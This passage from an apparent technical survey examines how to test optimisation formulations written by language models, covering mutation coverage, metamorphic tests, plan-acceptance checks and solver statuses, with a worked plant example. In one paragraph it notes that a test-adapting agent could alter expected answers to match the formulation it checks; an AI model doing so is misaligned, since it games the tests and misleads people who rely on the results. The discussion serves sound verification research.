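A test can catch a fault only if the fault changes the answer on that test's data. The model that omits the inspection limit passes the second test because making five housings leaves three inspection hours unused. The cap of six brackets has no effect in a plant with time for only two items, so small instances tend not to test limits that take effect only at full size. Conversely, the faulty constraint on three-city loops in the travelling salesman problem changes the answer only when there are exactly three cities. A good set of tests therefore varies the size of the problem and includes data that make each limit bind in turn.

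For somewhat larger instances, a short program can list the plans and keep the best valid one. The plant at its original size, for example, has 33 valid whole-number plans. The program doesn't need a solver, but it needs a yes-or-no test of whether a plan follows the rules. This test is easier to write than a formulation, though its writer can misread the description in the same way.

Past decisions are weaker evidence. If the plant made eight brackets and no housings last Tuesday, a faithful formulation has to allow that plan, and its optimal plan for Tuesday's data must be at least as profitable. The capped version fails because it forbids the plan. But nobody knows whether Tuesday's plan was the best available, and it may have relied on overtime that the description doesn't mention. Checking against past plans also can't detect a missing limit, because a formulation without the inspection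 limit allows all of them.

*Fully Automated Generation of Combinatorial Optimisation Systems Using Large Language Models* (Karapetyan, 2025) describes a system that asks the user for toy instances, each with a solution and its objective value. A language model writes one function that checks whether a solution is feasible and another that calculates its objective value. The system runs both on the user's examples before the language model writes the search code, so the rules and the objective are tested separately from the search. However, if every example is a valid solution, a feasibility function that accepts everything will pass. These tests also don't cover a fault that Karapetyan describes, in which the program returns feasible solutions but explores only a small part of the solution space, and an invented constraint, such as a cap on a plant, has the same effect.

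*Trust but Verify*, a slide deck for practitioners, recommends testing plans against rules that come from the business and don't mention optimisation. Its example is a model that chooses cables to connect wind turbines to offshore substations, with a limit on the number of cable types. The test sets the limit to one, solves a small instance and counts the types in the plan. The slides also warn that a match with a stored copy of the model shows only that nothing has changed. The stored copy may have been wrong from the start.

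### Tests that a language model writes

Writing tests by hand takes time, so Zadorojniy and colleagues at IBM Research built a system in which language models write them. The first agent turns the description into an interface, which defines the inputs and the form of the answer in terms of the problem itself. For the plant, the inputs would be the profits and the available hours, and the answer would be the numbers of housings and brackets and the profit. Because the tests use only this interface, they don't depend on how a formulation defines its variables.

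A second agent reads the description and the interface and writes the tests. A third writes an auxiliary optimisation model to check them. The system runs the tests on this model. If any fail, either the tests or the model could be wrong, so the system generates both again until the model passes or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

A fourth agent makes a mutant by inserting a fault into the auxiliary model, for example by changing the inspection limit from x + y ≤ 8 to x + y ≤ 7. If at least one test fails on the mutant, the tests have "killed" it. Mutation coverage is the share of mutants that the tests kill:

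$$
\text{mutation coverage} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants}} \times 100\% .
$$

To test a formulation from outside the system, a fifth agent adapts the tests to its names and inputs.

Zadorojniy and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from NLP4LP and excluded three whose descriptions were ambiguous. They ran two configurations twice on each problem, with one mutant per run. Coverage was 76% when they used OpenAI's o1-preview for every role and 69% when they used the weaker GPT-4o to write the auxiliary models. Both language models date from 2024, and a current one would probably write better tests.

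The difference between the two configurations could be due to chance. The paper includes a formula for the margin of error in coverage measured on M independent mutants, which holds with probability 1 − δ. For about 200 mutants and 95% confidence, it gives

$$
\sqrt{\frac{1}{2M}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{400}} \approx 0.096 ,
$$

or almost ten percentage points either way.

At 76% coverage, the tests missed 24% of the mutants, but some of those may be harmless, such as one that loosens a limit that other constraints already imply. The share of real faults missed may therefore differ from 24%. The mutations altered only constraints, so coverage doesn't measure how well the tests detect a wrong objective. It also doesn't measure false alarms, since a set of tests that rejected every formulation, even correct ones, would score 100%.

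A small second experiment measured false alarms. The researchers ran the o1-preview tests on nine formulations from the mixed configuration whose solutions differed from the benchmark's reference solutions. They checked the nine by hand, with some help from a language model, and judged seven correct despite the mismatch. The tests rejected both faulty formulations, one with a reversed inequality and the other with a wrong variable type. They also rejected two of the seven correct ones, so half of the four rejections were false alarms.

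This is encouraging, but two faulty formulations are too few to estimate a detection rate. A method that caught half of all faults would catch both a quarter of the time. The nine problems were also unusual, because the researchers selected for disagreement with the reference.

### What the theorems assume

Zadorojniy and colleagues also derive a minimum probability of detecting a fault. Take an LP with m constraints, d of which are binding at the optimum, and alter one constraint at random. Their theorem states that

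$$
P(\text{the tests detect the change}) \ge \frac{d}{m} .
$$

The proof assumes that the tests check whether the altered model keeps the old optimum, its value, or both. It also assumes that altering any binding constraint makes the old optimum infeasible. Lowering the inspection limit from eight hours to seven does rule out (2, 6), but raising it to nine leaves (2, 6) feasible, so the second assumption is false for changes that loosen a constraint.

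A test can still detect the looser limit if the optimal value changes. At the original profits, that value rises from 780 to 840. But if the profits were 120 and 60, both products would earn 60 dollars per machine-hour, so no plan could earn more than 600. The plan (2, 6) earns 600 and uses all the available hours of both kinds. Counting only the two limits, d and m are both 2, so the theorem implies that the tests will detect any change. Yet with nine inspection hours, (2, 6) is still feasible, optimal and worth 600, so a test that checks the plan and its value will pass.

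Detection therefore depends on the kind of fault as well as on which constraints bind. Li and Hai find that omissions leave the optimal value unchanged far more often than reversals do, and they derive separate conditions for detecting each.

The bound can also be low when its assumptions hold. If the plant's two non-negativity constraints are counted, m is 4 and the bound drops to 50%. At a typical corner of the feasible region, the number of binding constraints equals the number of variables, so an LP with 10 variables and 100 constraints has a bound of only 10%. But the bound applies to a single optimum, and a set of tests with different data can make different constraints bind and so detect many more faults.

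Another theorem states that adding faults to a formulation never makes it less likely to fail the tests. If so, the coverage measured on single faults would be a minimum for formulations with several faults. But the proof assumes that a mutant that fails the tests will still fail after another fault is added, which isn't always true.

The plant is a counterexample, because a second fault can hide the first. If the formulation omits the inspection limit, it returns (0, 10), worth 900, and fails a test whose known answer is 780. If it also includes the invented cap, it returns (2, 6), worth 780, and passes. The second fault could instead be a wrong number in a real constraint. If the plant could sell at most seven brackets and the formulation set the limit at six, the result would be the same. Two faults may rarely cancel out this exactly, but because they can, 76% is an estimate for single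 faults only.

### When the tests share the misreading

In this system, one language model writes the formulation from a description, and another produces the expected answers from the same description. Li and Hai therefore group the system with methods that use a language model to certify a language model's work.

In the telecoms problem, for instance, a natural test would have two demands sharing one wavelength on a single link. If GPT-5.6-Sol misread the problem in the same way when writing the test as when writing the formulation, the test's expected answer would count the link twice, so the test would accept the model's own formulation and reject a faithful one.

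The auxiliary model is a weak safeguard against this. The agent that writes it receives the tests as well as the description, so it can copy a mistake from the tests. Because the system regenerates both until they agree, it tends to discard random slips and keep shared misreadings. With o1-preview throughout, the system needed about 2.5 rounds on average to reach agreement, so most rounds ended in a mismatch.

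Zadorojniy and colleagues checked the final auxiliary models against the published optimal values and inspected many of the mismatches by hand. On average, they judged 87 of 97 models correct. The other ten either never passed their tests or passed them despite being wrong.

High mutation coverage doesn't rule out a misreading shared by the tests and the auxiliary model, because the mutants are altered copies of that model. If both leave out the inspection limit, no mutant can have a fault in that limit, so the tests could kill every mutant and still accept a formulation whose plan needs ten hours of inspection.

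The agent that adapts the tests to an outside formulation sees the formulation as well as the description, so while changing the names it could also change an expected answer to match what the formulation returns. Keeping the expected answers in a separate file that the agent can't edit would prevent this.

Surviving mutants could help a person break this circularity. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey of software testing, describes systems that use surviving mutants to find behaviour that the current tests don't distinguish. If a mutant with a cap of six brackets survived the plant's tests, a program could search for data on which the mutant and the original give different answers, such as profits of 60 and 90. The manager would then only need to say whether the plant can make eight brackets in a shift. The IBM system produces surviving mutants as a by-product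 and doesn't use them to create new tests.

### Answers from experts and trusted models

Experts can write tests that don't depend on a language model's reading of the problem. For *Chain-of-Experts* (2024), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 37 problems from academic papers, textbooks and industry. Three specialists spent nearly a month writing a formulation and at least five test cases for each problem. A language model's code counts as correct if it passes the tests for that problem.

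Experts can test requirements that the text only implies. One of the benchmark's problems, about planning production in a factory that may deliver orders late, mentions "zero lead times", meaning there is no delay between production orders. A specialist knows what this implies for stock in each period and can choose a test where it matters. A language model that misunderstands the phrase would probably write a test with the same mistake.

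Zadorojniy and colleagues object that this approach is too laborious and that five tests are generally too few. The first objection is hard to dispute for one-off problems. For *OR-License*, experts wrote programs to check plans for 31 consulting projects, but the original projects had taken an average of 4.7 months and about two experts each. The number of tests matters less than which faults they can expose. In the plant example, the test with profits of 60 and 90 catches all four silent errors, while the test with no inspection hours catches only two.

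If a trusted formulation already exists, a solver can supply as many known answers as needed. Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, used this method to evaluate a system that answers managers' "what if" questions. They started with working solver code for five scenarios, including workforce assignment and coffee distribution. They then wrote question templates, such as what would happen if a given supplier could not ship to a given roastery. A program fills in the names at random, and the template includes the correct change to the code, in this case a constraint that sets the shipment to zero. Solving the changed model gives the expected answer.

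The language model doesn't have to write the same code as the template. It could, for example, set the cost of the forbidden shipment to ten billion instead of adding a constraint. Both changes usually lead to the same plan. If the shipment is unavoidable, however, the constraint makes the problem infeasible, whereas the high cost produces a plan that uses the forbidden route. A test on ordinary data would miss this difference.

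Each template produces a set of questions, usually 10 to 30, and the language model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly. GPT-4 passed 93% of the sets when its prompt included ten examples from the same set, 84% when the examples came from other sets, and 59% with no examples. Li and colleagues report that some of the code ran without errors but was completely wrong, for instance because it matched the wrong text string.

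*Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach with 30 problems from IndustryOR. Experts wrote ten questions for each problem, and every question changes the data or the constraints. These benchmarks test whether a language model can modify a formulation that people already trust. They are useful for a company that runs the same planning model every week, but they can't check the first formulation of a new problem, because working out the expected answers requires a correct formulation.

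### Plans that a formulation must accept or reject

Checking whether a plan is possible is usually easier than working out which plan is best. In *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) therefore test a formulation with one valid plan, which it must accept, and several forbidden plans, which it must reject. Each forbidden plan breaks a single kind of rule. They used the method to train VRPCoder, a language model that writes solver code for vehicle routing problems, in which vehicles start from a depot and visit a set of customers at the lowest cost.

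Three plans are enough to catch all four silent errors in the plant example, and nobody has to work out an optimum. The plan (0, 8) is valid, (0, 9) breaks only the inspection limit, and (6, 0) breaks only the machine limit. The version with the invented cap rejects (0, 8), the versions that omit or reverse the inspection limit accept (0, 9), and the version with swapped machine-hours accepts (6, 0).

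Each forbidden plan should break only one rule. Making eleven brackets would exceed both of the plant's limits, on machine-hours and on inspection, so a formulation without the inspection limit would still reject that plan and the test would not reveal the omission.

Luo and colleagues normally build a valid plan for a routing problem by sending each vehicle to the nearest customer it can still serve. They then alter the plan by leaving out a customer, detaching a loop of customers from the depot, or putting a delivery before its pickup.

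Breaking a capacity limit takes more care, because vehicles often have room to spare. In one example, two vehicles carry loads of 14.5 and 16.1. Moving a customer changes the loads to 18.0 and 12.6, and the program then sets the capacity to 17.48, which allows both original loads but not the load of 18.0. Because the new limit is close to 18.0, the test can also catch a capacity that is slightly too high.

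To run a test, the program fixes the customer routes in the generated model, replaces the objective with a constant and uses the solver to check whether any solution remains. For forbidden plans, it also has to keep each route on a single vehicle. Otherwise, the solver could move some customers from the overloaded vehicle to another, and the model would appear to accept the forbidden plan when the solver had changed it.

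Because these tests ignore the objective, Luo and colleagues also compare the optimal value with a reference. Among 7,347 generated programs that had the right optimal value, 550 (7.5%) failed the plan tests. Of these, 450 lacked a constraint, and the other 100 had an added or overly strict constraint that excluded a valid plan. Over half of the omissions involved leaving out customers or allowing loops detached from the depot. The generators were Gemini-3.1-Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so strong language models also write faulty formulations that have the right value. The failure rate is close to the 6% that Li and Hai found with a much weaker generator on different problems.

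These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the other 6,797 programs had faults that the tests missed. The tests may miss errors that arise only when several constraints interact, and they don't directly check every rule about how vehicles leave and return to the depot.

Training results suggest that the failures were real faults. Luo and colleagues trained one version of VRPCoder on all 7,347 programs and another on the 6,797 that passed. The first solved 85.6% of 700 benchmark problems and the second 88.4%. After a further stage of training that rewarded correct programs, the scores were 93.0% with the plan tests and 89.0% without them. However, the benchmark compares only optimal values, so it doesn't measure how many of the final programs have faithful constraints.

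The known answers in this method still come from a correct formulation. Experts wrote reference code for each of 21 types of routing problem, and the program keeps a test plan only if the reference code accepts or rejects it as intended. This is practical for recurring types of problem because the experts do the work only once. For a new problem, the answers would have to come from someone who knows the business. A dispatcher could supply one route that a driver completed last week and another that no driver could finish within a shift, without knowing how to write the rules as inequalities.

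## Changing the data and watching how the optimum responds

Relaxing a limit can't make the best plan worse. If a plant can use up to nine hours of inspection time instead of eight, its maximum profit should stay the same or rise. If a formulation's optimal profit falls after this change, the formulation is faulty, and the check can show this without anyone working out the correct profit.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as checking relations among the results of several related runs instead of comparing each result with a known answer. It is usually hard to find relations that are certain to hold, but Li and Hai point out that optimisation has many proven ones. Textbooks have long described how an optimum moves when the data change, assuming that the formulation is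 right, and these tests use the same theory to check that assumption.

The relation that applies depends on the number's role in the text. In the plant, the ten machine-hours are a capacity, the two machine-hours per housing are a rate, and the 120 dollars are a reward. Li and Hai also include requirements (such as a minimum order), costs and ratios as roles. Identifying a number's role takes much less skill than writing a formulation.

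### The five per cent rule

ReLoop, a system built by Lian and colleagues, relies on the idea that changing a number that matters should change the optimum. A language model reads the description and lists constraints that the formulation should contain, along with the parameter that governs each one. It also lists the costs and revenues that belong in the objective. ReLoop tests up to ten items from each list.

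For each item, the program pushes the parameter to an extreme and solves the formulation again. It multiplies a capacity by 0.001 and a demand by 100. In the objective, it multiplies a cost by 0.001 and a revenue by 100. Any other parameter is multiplied by 0.01. If z\* is the original optimal value and z′ the new one, the relative change is

$$
r = \frac{|z' - z^{*}|}{|z^{*}|}.
$$

When r is below 5%, ReLoop warns that the constraint or term is probably missing. Between 5% and 30%, it records the result but takes no action. Above 30%, it treats the constraint or term as present. It also treats a constraint as present if the change makes the problem infeasible.

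In the plant example, ReLoop would cut the available inspection time from 8 hours to 0.008. The faithful formulation's profit falls from 780 dollars to 96 cents, which shows that it includes the limit. Profit stays at 900 dollars in the version that omits the limit, and ReLoop flags it. Profit also stays at 900 dollars in the version that reverses the limit, because requiring at least 0.008 hours of inspection rules out almost nothing.

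The version with swapped machine-hours passes if ReLoop tests the two limits and the two profits, because each still affects the total. Lian and colleagues say their method doesn't cover coefficients of the wrong size or formulations with a completely different structure. They also acknowledge that the same language model writes the formulation and lists the constraints to test, so a limit it overlooked in the formulation may be missing from the list too.

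A more serious problem is that a correct formulation may not respond either. Suppose the plant has storage space for 10,000 finished items. Multiplying this by 0.001 leaves space for ten, which is still more than the eight items the plant can inspect. The profit stays at 780, and ReLoop wrongly warns that the formulation is missing the storage limit.

Li and Hai prove that every threshold either produces false alarms or makes the test useless. For any threshold above zero, some faithful formulations have a tested capacity so large that another limit is still tighter after the capacity is cut. The optimal value then doesn't change, so the rule flags them. With a threshold of exactly zero, no change can be smaller than the threshold, so the rule never flags anything.

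Cutting the capacity to zero would fix the storage example, but not every case. In one of Li and Hai's examples, a bakery chain chooses which of three depots to operate. The cheapest plan closes the Aston depot, so Aston's capacity could fall to zero without affecting the cost.

Lian and colleagues report that their whole system's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point for lower thresholds between 1% and 10%. This is consistent with the proof, because a change of zero is below every threshold in that range.

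### Tests that a faithful formulation must pass

Li and Hai use only relations that every faithful formulation satisfies, so if the roles are right, a failed test proves that the formulation is faulty. They check that the formulation maximises or minimises as the text requires, and they run six other kinds of test.

The first test checks the direction in which the optimum moves. Raising a capacity keeps every plan that was already allowed and may add new ones, so the best plan can't get worse. In the plant, raising the inspection hours from 8 to 9 lifts the optimum from 780 to 840. The test requires only that the new value is at least 780, so it works without knowing the new optimum in advance. Similarly, raising the profit per bracket can't lower the optimum, because no plan earns less, and raising the machine time per housing can't improve it, because no new plan becomes possible. These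 arguments don't rely on fractional quantities being allowed, so they also hold for MILPs.

The curvature test relies on the diminishing returns of extra capacity in an LP. With 9, 10 and 11 inspection hours, the plant's best profits are 840, 900 and 900. The test requires the middle profit to be at least the average of the other two, which is 870.

The best plans for nine and eleven hours, (1, 8) and (0, 10), show why. The plan halfway between them, (0.5, 9), needs 9.5 inspection hours and ten machine-hours, so it is possible with ten hours of each. It earns 870, so the best plan for ten hours must earn at least that much. Averaging can produce half a housing, so Li and Hai drop any whole-number requirement before running this test. If the test fails, the formulation uses the number as something other than a plain limit, such as a coefficient.

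Another test sets a resource to zero. Suppose the plant had a contract to deliver two housings per shift. With no inspection hours, it couldn't fulfil the contract, so a faithful formulation must be infeasible. If the formulation omits the inspection limit, the solver will still return a plan, which proves the formulation wrong. Raising a requirement to an impossible level works the same way.

This test needs no threshold, but it requires first confirming that the change makes the problem infeasible. Li and Hai do this by solving a trusted formulation with the same change. The test doesn't apply to the original plant, where making nothing is always feasible.

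Another check raises an activity's cost until the best plan avoids it. The optimal value should then be the same as if the activity were banned. In a maximisation problem such as the plant example, the check can instead raise the amount of resources the activity uses. If a housing took a million machine-hours, the plant would in effect make only brackets and earn 720, the same as if housings were banned.

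Setting the profit on housings to zero wouldn't have the same effect as banning them, because a product that earns nothing can still be worth making if it lets the firm sell something else.

Li and Hai state that the two values become exactly equal once the number is large enough. This is true for costs, but with fractional housings the plant only gets closer and closer. At M machine-hours per housing, its best profit is

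$$
720 + \frac{60}{M-1}.
$$

In practice, their program allows for this. It solves the formulation at two very large values, M₁ and the much larger M₂, and compares the results with the value v₀ obtained by banning the activity. The formulation passes if

$$
|v(M_2) - v_0| \le \max\{\varepsilon,\; 4\,|v(M_1) - v(M_2)|\},
$$

where ε is a small tolerance. The gap may therefore be larger than the tolerance if it is still shrinking fast enough. This rule has a limit of its own. With M₁ at a million and M₂ at a billion, it rejected correct formulations in a specially constructed family whose costs had to exceed about five billion before the activity dropped out. Larger values of M₁ and M₂ fixed this.

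The next test sets all requirements to zero in a problem that only minimises costs. If a firm has nothing to deliver, the cheapest plan is to do nothing, and the cost must be zero. Any other result could come from an invented fixed charge or a hard-coded requirement.

The last test swaps the profit and machine time of housings with those of brackets. Each product needs an hour of inspection, and the plant's problem otherwise treats them the same way, so the swap only changes their names and the best profit must still be 780.

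Li and Hai add a second group of tests that need no roles. For example, tripling the objective must triple the optimal value, and deleting a constraint can't make the optimum worse. These relations hold for any MILP, including one for the wrong problem, so the tests can't detect a misreading of the prose. They catch programs that report a wrong value or otherwise use the solver incorrectly.

### The plant under both methods

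The table shows how the altered versions of the plant do under ReLoop's rule and under Li and Hai's tests. It treats the hour of inspection per item as a constant that the tests don't vary. The last row is the faithful formulation with storage for 10,000 items added to the problem.

| Version | Five per cent rule | Li and Hai's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection limit omitted | Flagged | Passes |
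| Inspection limit reversed | Flagged | Flagged: infeasible with 11 inspection hours |
| Machine-hours swapped | Passes | Flagged: earns 960 where 450 is required |
| Invented cap, y ≤ 6 | Passes | Passes |
| Objective doubled | Passes | Passes |
| Faithful, with ample storage | Flagged | Passes |

The reversed version earns 900 with eight, nine or ten inspection hours, so it passes the direction test. At eleven hours, it requires at least eleven items, but the machines have time for ten at most. The extra capacity has made the problem infeasible, which can't happen in a faithful formulation. A test that raised the limit by only an hour or two would have missed the fault.

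In the version with swapped machine-hours, the figure for housings is applied to brackets. Raising that figure to a million rules out brackets, and the optimum becomes eight housings, worth 960 dollars. Banning housings instead gives five brackets, worth 450 dollars. The two values should match, so the formulation fails the test. The test never uses the correct optimum of 720 dollars, because both values come from the faulty formulation.

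Li and Hai also list the exchange test as a way to catch swapped figures, but exchanging the two products whose figures were swapped can't reveal the error. The error is symmetric between them, so the profit is 960 before and after the exchange. Exchanging one of them with an equivalent third product could reveal it.

The version without the inspection limit earns 900 however many inspection hours there are, so it passes the direction test, which permits no change. The zero-resource test doesn't apply. If the tests could vary the inspection time per bracket, they could expose the omission by raising that time until brackets should no longer be worth making. The profit would stay at 900, while banning brackets would reduce it to 600. A manager could catch the omission more easily by supplying the known answer that a plant with no inspectors earns nothing.

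The invented cap changes how the formulation responds. With nine inspection hours, the maximum profit is still 780 in the capped version but 840 in the faithful one. The test requires only that the profit doesn't fall, so the capped version passes.

### How much they caught

Li and Hai tested 326 faithful formulations of word problems from the NL4OPT benchmark. They took each number's role from the benchmark's official annotations, so the roles didn't depend on a language model. Their tests flagged none of the formulations, while their reimplementation of ReLoop's rule flagged 54.9%, mostly because of generous capacities like the storage limit. They ran only ReLoop's detector, without the safeguards that follow it in the full system.

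They then inserted single faults, producing 6,947 mutants. The table shows the share of mutants each method flagged. If a trusted formulation is available, it establishes when tests such as the zero-resource test apply. Otherwise, the tests must rely on the candidate formulation alone.

| Change to the formulation | Mutants | Li and Hai, with a trusted formulation | Li and Hai, without one | Five per cent rule |
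|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint reversed | 849 | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint omitted | 846 | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 693 | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Objective term dropped | 647 | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Maximise and minimise confused | 326 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| Figures of two products swapped | 720 | 27.1% | 26.8% | 78.5% |
| Limit typed in as a fixed number | 709 | 60.8% | 37.5% | 91.3% |
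| Coefficient typed in as a fixed number | 755 | 38.8% | 38.8% | 94.8% |
| One number ten times too large | 750 | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Objective doubled | 326 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Redundant constraint added | 326 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

Li and Hai call the first five rows the core faults. With a trusted formulation, their tests caught 56.1% of the core faults and 44.5% of the faults across all eleven rows. Without one, which is the relevant case in deployment, they caught about 29% of the core faults and 29.2% overall.

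Omitted constraints account for much of the drop. With a trusted formulation, the zero-resource test caught every omission for which its precondition held, but it held for only 270 of the 846. Without a trusted formulation, the test caught none, because omitting a constraint also removes the number the test would change.

Their full system partly remedies this with a check outside the solver tests. A language model first lists the numbers in the text, and the system rejects any formulation that leaves out a listed number. If the list includes the plant's eight inspection hours, the system rejects a formulation that omits the limit before it reaches the solver. The check doesn't help if the list also lacks the number, or if the omitted rule has no number of its own.

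The five per cent rule flagged more mutants in almost every row, but it also flagged 54.9% of faithful formulations. It flagged the same share of formulations with a doubled objective, which is a harmless change, and only slightly more, 56.4%, of those that confused maximise and minimise. For omitted constraints and dropped terms, which it was designed to find, its rate was more than 30 percentage points higher than for faithful formulations. The rule therefore does detect missing parts, but a warning from it is weak evidence against any particular formulation.

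False alarms can make the final answer less accurate. In one experiment, Li and Hai removed flagged candidates before taking a majority vote among formulations written by Qwen2.5-7B. Without filtering, the vote was right on 43.6% of MAMO EasyLP problems. Filtering with the five per cent rule lowered this to 29.8%, because the rule discarded many correct candidates. Filtering with Li and Hai's own tests gave 42.4%, so those tests did little harm but didn't help choose an answer.

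*ORSMT* reports very different results for ReLoop. In a comparison labelled "ReLoop execution", ReLoop flagged 9.5% of the pairs whose formulas and code differed and 0.4% of the pairs that matched. The label may refer mainly to ReLoop's check that the code runs, which comes before the five per cent rule. The two studies also define a fault differently, since *ORSMT* counts only differences between formulas and code.

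The sound tests are most useful for catching errors that comparing optimal values misses. Using a trusted formulation, Li and Hai's tests caught 40.4% of the 1,321 mutants that kept the correct optimal value. They are also fast, taking about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per formulation on these small problems.

### Faults that the tests can't see

Some of the zeros in the table can be proved. Multiplying the whole objective by a positive number multiplies every observed value by that number, so all the relations still hold. The checks therefore miss this change, but missing it does no harm.

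The program also can't detect a constraint that has no effect on any data it tries. If someone added a cap of 50 brackets to the plant, it would make no difference if the plant had time for fewer than 50 in every test, but it could do harm years later, after the plant has grown. Testing a wider range of data reduces this risk, but any finite set of tests leaves some data untried.

The third blind spot is most unit errors in a single number. Suppose a formulation gives the profit on a housing as 1,200 dollars instead of 120. It behaves exactly like a faithful formulation of a plant where housings really earn 1,200. Raising the profit still helps, and making housings too unprofitable to produce still has the same effect as banning them. Tests that change one number at a time therefore can't find the error from the candidate formulation alone.

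The exchange test can find it. With the error, the optimal plan is five housings, for a total profit of 6,000 dollars. After the exchange, each housing has the brackets' profit of 90 dollars, which the formulation again multiplies by ten. The optimal plan is now eight housings, for a total of 7,200 dollars. The total has changed, so the formulation fails the test. Li and Hai caught 38.8% of such errors, nearly all with this test, which works only if the problem contains an equivalent product to exchange.

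The bakery example shows that failed tests can help locate an error, but also that the tests can still miss a lot. Li and Hai took a correct formulation and swapped the Brook depot's capacity of 190 crates with a store's requirement of 110. Two tests failed and pointed to the swapped numbers. Raising the supposed capacity made the problem infeasible, and raising the supposed requirement made the plan cheaper.

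They then deleted the constraint that lets Brook ship crates only if the chain pays to operate it. The reported cost fell from 2,760 dollars to 2,150, a difference equal to Brook's operating cost of 610. Every test still passed, because the deleted constraint didn't use any of the numbers in a way that the tests could vary. The formulation also runs without errors, so a user who didn't know that the correct cost was 2,760 dollars would have no reason to doubt the result.

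### When the roles are wrong

The guarantee of no false alarms depends on each number's role being correct, and in deployment a language model has to extract these roles. In Li and Hai's system, one call to the language model lists each number with its value, its role and the product or activity it belongs to. A second call writes the formulation and has to refer to the numbers by their labels in this list. The program can therefore find exactly where each number goes, which is hard to do in free-form code.

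A wrong role label can make a faithful formulation fail the direction test. Suppose the extraction step labels the two machine-hours per housing as a capacity. Under the test, raising a capacity should help, but raising this number to three lowers the best profit from 780 to 750. The test therefore flags the formulation, although only the label is wrong.

Qwen2.5-7B wrote 562 formulations of NL4OPT problems that had the right optimal value, and the tests flagged 155 of them (27.6%). A language model classified all 155 flags, and people then reviewed every apparent violation, every doubtful case and a sample of the rest.

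| What the review found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The test exposed a real fault | 5 | 3.2% |
| The label was wrong, but the formulation had another fault | 31 | 20.0% |
| The label was wrong and the formulation was faithful | 119 | 76.8% |

The 119 false alarms arose mainly because the extraction step labelled rates per unit as limits, labelled costs that belonged in a budget constraint as part of the objective, or divided activities more finely than the formulation did. In the second row, the formulations were faulty, but the failed test pointed to the wrong part, so a repair based on it could easily have changed something correct.

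In all three cases, the label contradicts the way the formulation uses the number. Li and Hai therefore tried skipping a test whenever this happens. On the NL4OPT candidates, flags on formulations with the right value fell from 155 to 13, and the share of all flags that were on wrong values rose from 62.7% to 92.0%. But the tests caught only 15.9% of the candidates with wrong values, down from 27.6%. A formulation can also contradict a correct label because the formulation is wrong, and the skipped test might have caught the error.

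Across four benchmarks, Li and Hai estimate that the stricter version is worthwhile if using a wrong formulation costs more than about 1.4 times as much as reviewing a flag. That estimate is for a weak generator that made many mistakes. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-flash was nearly always right on NL4OPT, and most of the strict version's flags there came from extraction errors. The version that skipped contradictory tests flagged only one candidate. On the harder MAMO ComplexLP, the tests flagged 17 of DeepSeek's candidates, and all 17 had the wrong value.

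### Formulations that respond to another party

In some systems, other programs change the data as part of normal operation. *OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) studies a retailer and a supplier that must agree on order quantities without revealing their costs to each other. A language model writes the supplier's formulation from a description, and the researchers observe how it behaves in a short negotiation with an expert-written formulation for the retailer.

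A coordinating program runs the negotiation. For a single quantity q, the supplier solves

$$
\min_{q} \; f(q) - \lambda q + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(q - z)^2 ,
$$

where f(q) is its private cost, λ is the price signal, z is the current joint plan and ρ sets the penalty for departing from that plan. The coordinator averages the two parties' proposals to get a new plan. It then adds ρ(z − q) to the supplier's price, so a supplier that offers less than the plan sees a higher price in the next round. The rounds continue until the proposals agree closely enough or the program reaches its limit of 300.

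A higher price for an item should never lead the supplier to offer less of it. Suppose the best offers at prices λ₁ and λ₂ are q₁ and q₂, with everything else unchanged. Each offer is at least as good as the other at its own price, and adding those two inequalities gives

$$
(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(q_2 - q_1) \ge 0 .
$$

This is another direction test. Xu and colleagues apply it to four quantities and report a fault if most move the wrong way. OptiLoop has ten other checks. Some monitor the negotiation for problems such as proposals that are all zero or never converge. Others search the code for costs that it never uses or multiplies by fixed data instead of a decision variable.

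In one scenario, every warehouse receives 25 units of each product per week, and the text also gives a cost for making each product. The language model treated production as a source of supply on top of the 25 units. The solver set production to zero and filled the orders from the weekly deliveries, so the supplier never paid to make anything. The code looked reasonable and returned workable plans, but OptiLoop detected the fault because the supplier reported being better off when the retailer asked for larger orders.

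That last check is unsound because a supplier may really be better off with a larger order if stock is expensive to store. Xu and colleagues treat it as supporting evidence, and a language model uses it with the other results to decide whether to accept the formulation, correct the code or write a new formulation.

On 40 test scenarios, 66.0% of the suppliers' formulations matched the reference objective after ordinary checks that the code ran and solved. With the negotiation, the code checks and the resulting repairs, 80.0% matched. Adding lessons from earlier scenarios raised this to 93.0%. These figures measure the whole system after repairs, so they don't include detection or false alarm rates.

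A smaller comparison tested the two kinds of evidence separately and together in 13 scenarios where the formulation had passed the ordinary checks or run out of attempts but still didn't match. Evidence from the code alone led to a correct repair in four scenarios, evidence from the negotiation alone in five, and both together in eight. Some faults therefore show up only in how a formulation behaves, though 13 scenarios are too few to measure the difference well.

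The method needs a trusted formulation for the other party, which a company might have if it regularly brings new suppliers into the same system. It also tests only the quantities and prices that come up in the negotiation. Some of the remaining failures involved costs that change at higher volumes, such as overtime pay. A formulation with the wrong overtime cost can respond correctly throughout a short negotiation if the orders never require overtime.

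## Checking the returned solution

Tests with changed data require solving a formulation many times and comparing the results. Solving it once and examining the result takes less computation. The first check is the solver's status, such as "optimal" or "infeasible". A separate program can then calculate from the returned plan whether it meets each stated requirement and how much it earns. Finally, a person or a language model can judge whether the plan makes sense in practice.

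### What the solver's status means

An "unbounded" status almost always means the formulation has a fault, since no plant can earn an infinite profit. An "infeasible" status is harder to interpret. If the plant had promised a customer nine items in one shift, a faithful formulation would be infeasible, because the plant can inspect only eight. In that case, a system that keeps revising the formulation until the solver finds a plan might remove a real limit.

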